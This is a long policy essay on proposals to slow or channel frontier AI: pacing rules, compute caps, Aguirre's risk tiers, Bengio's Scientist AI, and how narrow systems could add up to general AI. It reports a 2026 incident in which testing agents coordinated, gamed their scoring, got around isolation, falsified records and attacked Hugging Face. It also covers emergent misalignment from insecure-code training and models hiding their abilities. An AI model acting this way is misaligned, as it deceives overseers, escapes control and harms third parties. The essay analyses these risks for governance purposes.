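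This is a strong argument against relying on safety cases alone. A cap is easier to check, but it slows useful and dangerous research alike and cannot identify a model that should not be released. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, despite the difficult judgements involved, because the alternative is to let companies judge themselves. Westover would begin with blunter limits, such as requiring a six-month wait or limiting research computing to 10% of what companies spend at the end of 2026, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

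### China and the length of the lead

The usual objection to slowing down alone is that China would catch up. Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The 60–90-day wait would fit within that lead, but a cap that delayed progress by a year might use up all of it.

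However, the lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese companies learn from American ones, both by stealing their methods and by distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). If American models improved more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy. Amodei also wants to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, block China's remote access to data centres and improve security at AI companies.

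In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks a lead of a few months matters less than America's roughly ninefold advantage in AI computing power. As AI does more of the work, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, and more AI workers across its economy and armed forces. Parrack says this could fail if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, or if export controls stopped working. With this computing advantage, a short slowdown looks like an acceptable risk for the US, provided the controls hold.

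Slowing down might also encourage China to do the same, but China has not done so yet. Beijing dismissed Amodei's September proposal as "fearmongering", according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026). Singer thinks China's position may change as its own companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their models.

### Would the rules favour the leading companies?

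Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term describes an industry bending regulation to serve its own interests. Karpf makes a similar charge from the opposite political side. He says Anthropic, which is ahead, is asking the government to require the testing and auditing it already does. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but would rather have the government enforce existing law more aggressively, as former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan has urged.

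The charge is most convincing for testing and paperwork, which are a much heavier burden for small companies than for large ones. It is weaker for waiting periods, since the company with the best unreleased model loses the most by waiting. Legislators can also exempt small companies. Amodei accepts that "no one should trust self-regulation" by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can endanger the public. A rule that benefits a company can still be worth having, but the benefit is a good reason to let people outside the industry write the details.

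### The cost of delay in lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured disease and ageing could save most of those who would otherwise die later. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, the figure that results if everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when

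(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom allows for safety research, waiting is often better. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research cuts it by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting raises the chance of a successful launch by five percentage points. About 2.5% of people would die during that year, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so their deaths offset only about 1.25 points of the gain. On these numbers, waiting remains worthwhile for roughly nine years. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a single-digit number of years, and that launching as soon as possible is often best when the initial risk is low.

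Bostrom counts only people alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a much longer delay to avoid extinction, as Bostrom argued in 2003. The benefits are also speculative, since nobody knows whether superintelligence would quickly end ageing.

Even on Bostrom's terms, the argument is a weak objection to a short delay. About ten million people die in two months, roughly an eighth of one percent of the world's population. A two-month delay would therefore be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of universal death by more than an eighth of a percentage point, even if superintelligence would have saved all ten million. Bostrom prefers to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Westover's cliff analogy is an objection to this plan.

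### Whether domestic limits are enough

Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects that to take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try to negotiate a deal such as Plan A, and resume slowly only if China were determined to race regardless. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) also doubts that careful management and moderate caution will be enough.

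A year or two of domestic pacing could remove much of the danger if Amodei is right about the science. If Lifland is right, the same laws would mainly provide time to negotiate a treaty and working inspection methods for it to use. The laws would be useful either way, but a government that expected them to solve the problem might not negotiate urgently enough.

### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

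The federal government's main response so far is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members. None of these limits the speed of development, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

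*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, but Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text does mention possible future laws.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December, none of which was law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's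 fifth principle because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override the veto was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may now be more willing to cooperate.

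California may act sooner. SB 27, a state bill introduced in December, would cap research computing and impose a waiting period from 1 April 2027, though it does not yet specify the size of either. It would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* but warn that it exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A new model below that threshold could already be better at research than the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow. Startups could also do the restricted research for the big companies. The bill would not require independent checks of companies' computing reports until October 2028, but Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for full automation of AI research all fall in 2027.

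## Slowing general AI while advancing narrow AI: where the line is drawn

Waiting periods and computing caps slow every frontier model, whatever people use it for. The hybrid approach would instead slow general AI and encourage narrow AI, so it needs a definition of "general" that a regulator can apply.

### Three properties and five tiers

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives the fullest version of this proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system carries out complex tasks without much human oversight. A general system handles many kinds of task, including some its developers never trained it for. An intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Full AGI, in Aguirre's sense, would do nearly all mental work at or above the level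 of top experts, a stricter standard than doing roughly any mental task a person can.

The rules for a system would depend on how many of the three properties it has:

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
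| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limits on harm, human control and a permanent off-switch |
| RT-4 | Above either compute limit | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

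AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is strong only in intelligence. Aguirre rates self-driving cars as autonomous but not general, and GPT-4 as general but neither autonomous nor expert. These systems would mostly face light rules. A 2026 coding agent, which can work alone for a day on problems in many fields, would probably belong in RT-3. Aguirre would put an expert system in a dangerous subject, such as virology, into a higher tier even if it were narrow and only answered questions.

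RT-3 would let a company build AGI below the compute limits if the company could guarantee that people would stay in control. Keep The Future Human defines a guarantee as a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. Researchers can prove such properties for short programs but not for today's large models, so for now the requirement would work much like a ban.

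Legislation takes years, so Aguirre would start with liability. Someone harmed by a product often has to show that its maker was at fault. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital could recover the whole loss from any one of the model's developer, the company hosting it or the firm that built the agent, and those companies would then divide the bill. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence and could face criminal charges in the worst cases.

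Companies could return to ordinary liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive, small or reliably controllable. That would give them a reason to build tools instead of AGI. But a company can only pay damages up to what it owns, so the threat of liability deters expensive accidents better than catastrophes. Aguirre accepts this and expects regulation to take over.

### What the compute limits would allow

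Aguirre gives example limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP a second for running a system. The United States would first ask companies to stop larger training runs, then require licences, and then negotiate an international agreement. Chips would help enforce the limits by needing regular permission to keep working and stopping once they had used the computation their licence allowed. Regulators could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the sender.

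The training limit was higher than any known training run in March 2025, and it would still have permitted most of the models released since. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than a tenth of it, and Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-6 Astra would fall just under it. Aguirre counts more computation than companies usually do, including data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any larger model that supplied training text. Even so, most of those Claude models would exceed the limit only if their totals were more than ten times Anthropic's figures.

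Some frontier models might qualify for lighter liability. Aguirre would exempt models below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps, which means at most 10^26 FLOP for training. If regulators chose 10^26, a developer could claim the exemption for a frontier model trained with less compute, provided it also ran slowly enough. Regulators would therefore have to set the threshold much lower to avoid exempting the systems Aguirre is worried about.

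The limit on running speed is also loose. It equals the peak output of about 100,000 H100s. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP a second to produce text about as fast as a person thinks, so the limit would allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies to work together. Live Science reported that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem whose solution the company announced in September 2026. If each agent needed as much computation as Aguirre estimates for GPT-4, all of them could have run together within the limit.

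Aguirre intends the compute limits mainly to prevent superintelligence, and would lower them as algorithms improved. *Keep the Future Human* concedes that a compute limit is unlikely to stop disruptive AGI unless it is quite low. The tiers and liability rules would have to stop it, and they depend on regulators recognising which systems are general.

### Four ways to define "narrow"

A regulator could define narrow AI by its subject, how independently it acts, the compute used to train it, or what it can do in tests. The table applies each definition to four systems. For compute, it uses 10^25 FLOP, above which Aguirre would require developers to report training runs.

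| System | Subject | Autonomy | Compute | Tested ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Self-driving car | Narrow | Not narrow | Probably narrow | Narrow |
| Coding agent | Disputed | Not narrow | Depends on the model | Not narrow |
| Chatbot | Not narrow | Narrow | Depends on the model | Not narrow |

Only AlphaFold falls on the same side of the line under every test. A self-driving car can do little besides drive, but it fails the autonomy test because it makes thousands of decisions without human approval. A chatbot that only answers questions passes, even if its knowledge of chemistry exceeds that of most chemists.

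Coding agents show the weakness of defining narrow AI by subject. A developer could call its coding agent narrow because it specializes in software, but software runs banks, laboratories and power stations, and an agent that writes it well can also write the code for training another AI.

Compute is the easiest of the four to measure and the least closely related to narrowness. DeepSeek-R1, a general model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took about 10^24, and the DNA model Evo 2 took about 2 × 10^24. A limit of 10^25 would allow all three, and a limit just below 10^24 would restrict all three. A limit of 3 × 10^24 would restrict only DeepSeek-R1, but it would stop separating general models from narrow ones once someone trained a larger biology model or a general model that needed less compute.

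Testing sorts the four systems best. An evaluator gives a system tasks from many fields and calls it narrow if it fails at those outside its own field. But testing can't be done until the system exists, and a capable model may hide what it can do. A narrow system can also be dangerous, as in the virology example, so regulators would need a separate test for harmful skills.

Aguirre combines these definitions and adds a useful rule that a system counts as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. Developers often build a chatbot and a coding agent on the same model, with extra software that lets the agent use tools. Under this rule both would count as autonomous, and the most capable chatbots would move up to RT-3.

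The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already defines a general-purpose model in law as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, no matter how the developer sells it. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A large model that only transcribes speech would not count, and neither would AlphaFold or a typical driving system. The models behind a chatbot and a coding agent would both count, because the definition applies to the model and not the product built on it.

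Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that it poses systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for serious dangers, report incidents and protect it from theft. These duties do not stop anyone from building AGI, which Aguirre considers a serious flaw. But the Act shows that legislators can write a workable definition of generality when meeting it mostly means extra safety work, though companies would have much more reason to dispute the definition if it triggered a ban.

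### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would restrict what AI does rather than what it knows. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. Researchers could use the system to speed up science, to check the actions of AI agents, and eventually to study how to build superintelligence more safely.

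Such a system could cover every subject, so it would be narrow only in its autonomy. *Research*, from LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). Bengio's team wants as much intelligence as possible with little of the other two. Aguirre would also allow such systems, as powerful "oracles" that answer questions, but worries that people could easily make them autonomous.

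In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how the system would work. They think current training can give models goals that nobody chose, because models first imitate people, who have goals, and are then rewarded for answers that people like. Their design starts by relabelling the training data. It labels a company's claim that its drug works as something the company said, and labels only measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts. The system must then weigh the evidence to judge whether the drug works.

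The system, called the Predictor, learns to estimate

P(y | x, D)

which is the probability that statement y is true, given the context x and the training data D. Suppose one drug in ten of a certain kind works. Companies announce success for 90% of the drugs that work and 60% of those that do not. An announcement then raises the probability from 10% to only about 14%, because 0.09/(0.09 + 0.54) = 0.14. If a trial that detects 80% of working drugs and wrongly approves 5% of the others also gives a positive result, the probability rises to about 73%. A model that imitated the announcements would sound confident much too early.

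For harder questions, another component proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each is to be true and uses them in its answer, so people can inspect its reasoning.

Bengio's main safety rule is that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions. For example, if developers rewarded a system that forecasts bank runs whenever a published forecast came true, it could learn to make forecasts alarming enough to cause a run. The rule also bars developers from choosing between versions of a system by how well they performed after release. When the system is in use, separate software uses the Predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if releasing it would add too much risk.

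Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the data equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

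The proof is reassuring only if C and R are small, and nobody has measured either for a working system. Bengio's team argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because training never rewards harm. The second claim is harder to accept on theory alone. Training is powerful because it finds rare arrangements of weights, and it might favour dangerous ones by accident. The team acknowledges this and proposes experiments to test its assumptions.

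The proof also doesn't cover misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents built on the Predictor. The team has specified what the relabelled data should look like but has no complete method for producing it. The missing method may be the largest practical gap, since most writing mixes fact with opinion.

LawZero has grown quickly. It began with $40 million from philanthropists and had about 40 staff by July 2026, according to Patriquin's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). Nvidia donated computing power that month (LawZero, 2026), and in September Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, according to LawZero's press release. In *How to keep AI in check*, Be Giant expects the first working products in 2027. The first is meant to check what other companies' models do and block actions that seem too risky.

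Bengio told Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours that the Predictor could also become a capable agent and stay safe. This would make it more competitive, but the July proof does not cover such agents. Wiblin reports that critics doubt the design would be as sound in practice as in theory, or would arrive in time to matter, given how fast and expensive frontier development is. A guardrail is a more realistic first goal because it could be useful without matching frontier models at everything.

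### Protective technologies first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a broader version of the hybrid approach in 2002, which he called "differential technological development". Governments and researchers would delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. The order matters even if every technology arrives eventually. A city that installs air filters before someone releases an engineered virus will lose fewer people than one that installs them afterwards.

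Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, developed a similar idea in the 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls it "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can mean defensive, decentralised or democratic. The essay recommends faster work on technologies such as air filtering, early detection of epidemics, secure software and tools that help people judge what is true. Buterin prefers protections that don't need a central authority to decide who is trustworthy. In 2025 he added an emergency option for governments to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, using chips that need regular permission to run.

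Keep The Future Human applies the same thinking to national security. It recommends that the American government fund AI tools for rewriting existing software so that engineers can prove it is secure.

Many technologies do not fit into either category. Claude Mythos, for example, is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Because it is also a general model, a government that had held back general AI might have denied defenders one of their best tools. Defenders also have more to do than attackers. If an organisation with 1,000 computers repairs 99% of them, ten are still vulnerable.

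The strongest candidates are therefore technologies that are hard to turn into weapons, such as air filters, which remove both natural and engineered viruses. Governments could fund these now without deciding which AI systems are narrow.

### What narrow AI can deliver

Keep The Future Human predicts that people would "lose surprisingly little" by using only tools, and AlphaFold is good evidence for this. Biologists took about half a century to work out the structures of fewer than 200,000 proteins in the laboratory. By 2022, Google DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million. Two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Training the system took only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of Aguirre's limit. However, knowing a protein's structure is only an early step towards developing a drug.

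The drug rentosertib has gone further. Insilico Medicine used specialised AI systems to choose a protein involved in lung scarring and design a molecule that blocks it, and had a candidate in about 18 months, by early 2021. In a later trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 ml more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20 ml. The trial was small and short, so the company began a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval, in September 2026. Its lead investigator expects approval in another three to four years if all goes well.

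On that schedule, the drug would need about nine years of testing after 18 months of design. An AI that designed the molecule in a day would shorten the whole process by only about a seventh. General AI might help more by choosing better drugs to test, since roughly nine in ten that enter human trials fail. Checking its choices would still require trials in patients, which take time.

Mathematics is the best evidence against relying on narrow AI. In 2024 the leading systems were narrow. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit.

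General models then began to produce research results. In February 2026 mathematicians released First Proof, a test of ten problems whose solutions AI could not have seen, and OpenAI reported solving six, according to Anthropic (2026). By October, OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and its AI and an internal Claude model had each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain logic problems are for computers. Specialised proof-checking software still helped because it could confirm the results. But a policy that had allowed only specialised AI would probably have delayed these discoveries.

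Medicine may not follow the same pattern. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that an AI can try huge numbers of mathematical ideas because it can check each answer at almost no cost, often as soon as it produces one. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each gives only part of the answer. General AI would therefore have a smaller advantage in medicine until laboratories could test its ideas much faster. Zitnik still expects AI that can reason over biomedical data for days or months to be useful, and several such systems have already produced findings that laboratories confirmed.

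Aguirre replies that whatever AI tools cannot deliver can wait, because nearly everyone will still benefit if people build AGI safely later, whereas a disaster would be permanent. "Nearly everyone" excludes the people who would die in the meantime, about 7–8% of the world's population over a ten-year delay. By the same reasoning as for a two-month delay, a ten-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by about eight percentage points, even if AGI could have saved all those people. If narrow AI could prevent a third of those deaths, a cut of about five points would be enough.

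Someone who puts the total risk at 2% would reject that trade, while someone who puts it at 20% could reasonably accept it, provided the ten years went into making AGI safer. The evidence from mathematics makes little difference to this calculation, because slower progress in mathematics would cause few deaths. Evidence that general models outperform specialists in medicine as clearly as they do in mathematics would matter much more.

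## How general AI could arrive through narrow systems

Critics of the hybrid approach expect general AI to arrive even if every developer keeps to narrow systems. They describe four routes: training for one field may give a system skills in others, users may turn tools into agents, many narrow systems may combine into something general, and narrow AI may speed up the research that produces general AI. A rule that blocks one route may not block the others.

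### Skills that spread beyond one field

A developer who wants a specialist system often starts with a general language model and trains it further on one subject. The extra training may teach the model methods that also help in other subjects, such as breaking a problem into steps and checking each one. The system then improves at subjects that neither the developer nor the regulator had in mind, and nobody notices unless someone tests it on those subjects.

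In 2025 Andrew Zhao of Tsinghua University and colleagues trained two small language models to invent and solve programming puzzles, while ordinary software ran the programs to check the answers. The training included no mathematics problems, but the models' average scores on a set of mathematics tests rose by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points. The larger gain was in the model that started as a programming specialist. Other programming models trained with reinforcement learning gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics, so the effect depends heavily on the training method.

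Maggie Huan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year. They tested more than 20 models trained to reason and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other fields. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved it in other fields, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse in them.

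Bad behaviour learned in a narrow task can also spread to other tasks. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes writing that AI should enslave people. The training changed the model's behaviour rather than its ability, but tests confined to programming would have missed the change.

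Recent progress in frontier AI suggests that gains in one skill do not readily carry over to others. Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have focused their training on these areas, where software can check the answers. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test whose setup has not been a focus of recent training, but it had too little data to be sure.

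All the experiments also began with models that had already been trained on text about almost every subject, so the further training may have drawn out skills that were already there. AlphaFold learned from data about proteins, and more of the same data would not teach it contract law. A regulator could therefore treat anything built on a general model as general, whatever the product's label. Few of today's coding or research assistants would then count as narrow, but the test would be fairly easy to apply because developers know which model they started from.

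### Tools that become agents

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made an early case for stopping at AI tools. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. One of his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent with goals. He pointed out that Google Maps plans routes far better than a person can, but only displays them and lets the driver decide whether to follow one.

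Karnofsky divided such a program's work into two steps. The program first calculates which action would score best on some measure, given the data it has. It then either shows the result to a person, which makes it a tool, or carries out the action, which makes it an agent. Since a programmer can write the calculation without the code that carries out the action, he expected that even AGI could run as a tool, with no reason to deceive its users. If the tool needed more data, it could explain what to collect and why.

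He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway to gain power over their rivals. He replied that anyone who did so would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, argues that such measures would face constant pressure because agents are more useful. Its first reason is speed. Suppose an AI drafts a software change in an hour and a person takes another hour to check it. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the job still takes 66 minutes, down from 120. Removing the check cuts it to six. As the AI gets faster, the person's check takes up a larger share of the total time.

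The person's contribution may also shrink. When people and computers first played chess as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough training the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can also choose what to look up, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a problem, while a tool can use only what people give it. Karnofsky had partly allowed for this by suggesting that people could stop reviewing some of a tool's requests for data once those requests had proved reliable. A tool might also gradually become an agent this way.

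The market has mostly moved from tools to agents, as Gwern predicted, though it took some years. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only answer questions. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, and within about two weeks a programmer had published Auto-GPT, free software that ran the model in a loop so it could set itself tasks and use tools. Auto-GPT often got stuck, but the models behind such software kept improving. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) reported that most models could still manage only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. A year later, the leading coding agents can work alone for a day.

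A ban on agents might still work. Gwern expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", but accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters could slow their adoption. A law can make agents worse for the companies that use them, for example by imposing the strict liability Aguirre proposes. Such a law would have to cover people who run models as well as those who train them, because Auto-GPT needed no new training and was built by someone outside OpenAI.

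### Many narrow systems working as one

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, described how AI could become general without anyone building a general system. He pictured AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. One service would develop new services whenever a customer asked for something that no existing service could do. The collection as a whole could then learn to do almost anything, although each service had a limited job.

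Drexler saw this mainly as good news. People would direct the services, and services could compete and check one another's work. He also argued that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI. Gwern's point about speed is weaker for such decisions, because a company that decides once a year which market to enter loses little by letting its directors take a week. But Drexler warned that the services could help bad actors, or help someone develop a dangerous agent.

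Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, are more worried. They argue that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is general by itself. In their example, four agents produce a financial analysis of a company that none of them could do alone. One coordinates the others and writes the final report, a second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and profit from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to find the trends.

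Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to drive the move to groups of narrow systems. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialized models and software that sends each task to the right one. Shared standards already let agents from different companies find and call one another. General ability could then build up slowly as people add specialized agents, or jump when someone releases better software for coordinating them. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the group as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the goals and hired human experts only for narrow jobs.

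Errors accumulate in long chains of narrow systems. If a job takes 20 steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 36% of the time. If another agent checks each step, catches nine out of ten errors and sends the work back until it passes, the job succeeds about 90% of the time. Patchwork AGI therefore depends on how well agents can check one another as well as on how many skills they have between them.

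In *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, Puelma Touzel (2026) models mathematically how a group might become organised. Pairs of agents repeatedly choose whether to go or defer, like drivers meeting on a narrow bridge. Each scores −1 if both go and 3 if both defer. If only one goes, it scores 6 and the other scores 2, an average of 4. Agents that choose at random, with no signal about who should go, average only 2.5, so they gain by settling into roles.

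In the model, each agent's past choices affect how others see it, which affects the choices it makes next. Roles emerge when a quantity called the loop gain rises above one:

Λ = identity persistence × cognitive capacity × signal quality × strength of shared conventions

Suppose the product is 0.9. If the platform that hosts the agents makes their signals 20% clearer, the product rises to 1.08 and the group organises itself, though no agent has become more capable. Tests of each agent's ability would not show this change, but they could still be useful because more capable agents also raise the product.

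Some groups in the model take on roles one after another, while others do so in a sudden avalanche. Puelma Touzel shows that an observer could predict which will happen by tracking small differences between agents beforehand. The platform's operator could then make signals noisier or change the rules to keep the group below the threshold. However, the model is very simple, and taking turns on a bridge is very different from general intelligence.

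### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example of agents organising without anyone asking them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR staff members and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research found during six days at OpenAI examining the attack.

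OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills and meant each to work alone. Some of their tasks were unintentionally impossible. A few agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Within hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were taking part, and eventually about 1,200 exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents soon began to divide up the work. One acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. METR concludes that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone. About 700 agents then joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

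These numbers are approximate because METR had to rely heavily on AI to read the records, and it describes that AI as often unreliable. The incident is only partial evidence for patchwork AGI, since the agents ran on general models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and were not narrow tools that became general by combining. They also had closely related tasks and a shared reason to cheat. The incident does show that a group of agents can develop a coordinator and a division of labour that nobody designed, and that keeping agents apart is harder than it sounds.

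Tomašev and colleagues had proposed four layers of protection seven months earlier:

- **Market rules.** Agents would work in a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside. Each would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner, and might have to put down a deposit that it would lose by causing harm. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity that suddenly accelerated.
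- **Standards for each agent.** Before joining, an agent would have to resist manipulation and stop when an authorised person told it to.
- **Monitoring.** Overseers would look for sudden jumps in what the group could do and for clusters of agents that worked together unusually closely. They would keep some of their alarm thresholds secret, so that agents could not stay just below them.
- **Law.** Courts could hold a group of agents responsible as a single body, as they do a company, and insurers would charge more for riskier agents.

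Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of the four layers missed one dangerous event in ten, independently of the others, only one in 10,000 would get past them all. If the same weakness defeated all four, one in ten could get through. The Hugging Face incident gives some reason to fear such a shared weakness. The agents got around their isolation, and about 7% of the records METR checked contained small falsifications by the agents, so the same group weakened both the barriers and the evidence that monitors would use.

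Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures do not exist yet. They also point out that agents are useful because they affect the outside world, and that every connection that lets them do so is a possible escape route. Still, they think a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because it is easier to observe messages between agents than to interpret what happens inside one model.

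### A rule that permits the parts but not the whole

Suppose a law lists ten professional tasks, such as analysing a company's accounts, reviewing a contract and planning a chemistry experiment. It defines a system as general if it can do at least seven of them as well as an expert, and forbids anyone to run a general system unless a person approves its actions.

The four agents in the financial example would each pass easily. Neither the agent that searches for filings nor the one that reads them can do any of the ten jobs. When the four are connected, they can analyse accounts. If their owner adds specialists in contracts, chemistry and a few other subjects, the same coordinator might manage eight of the ten jobs. The combined system would then be illegal, even though each agent in it is legal. But if different companies supply the agents and a customer connects them, none of the suppliers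 has a general system to submit for testing.

To enforce the law, a regulator would have to decide where one system ends and another begins. It could, for example, measure how often agents call one another and treat those that regularly work together as a single system. For this, it would need records from every company involved, including some in other countries.

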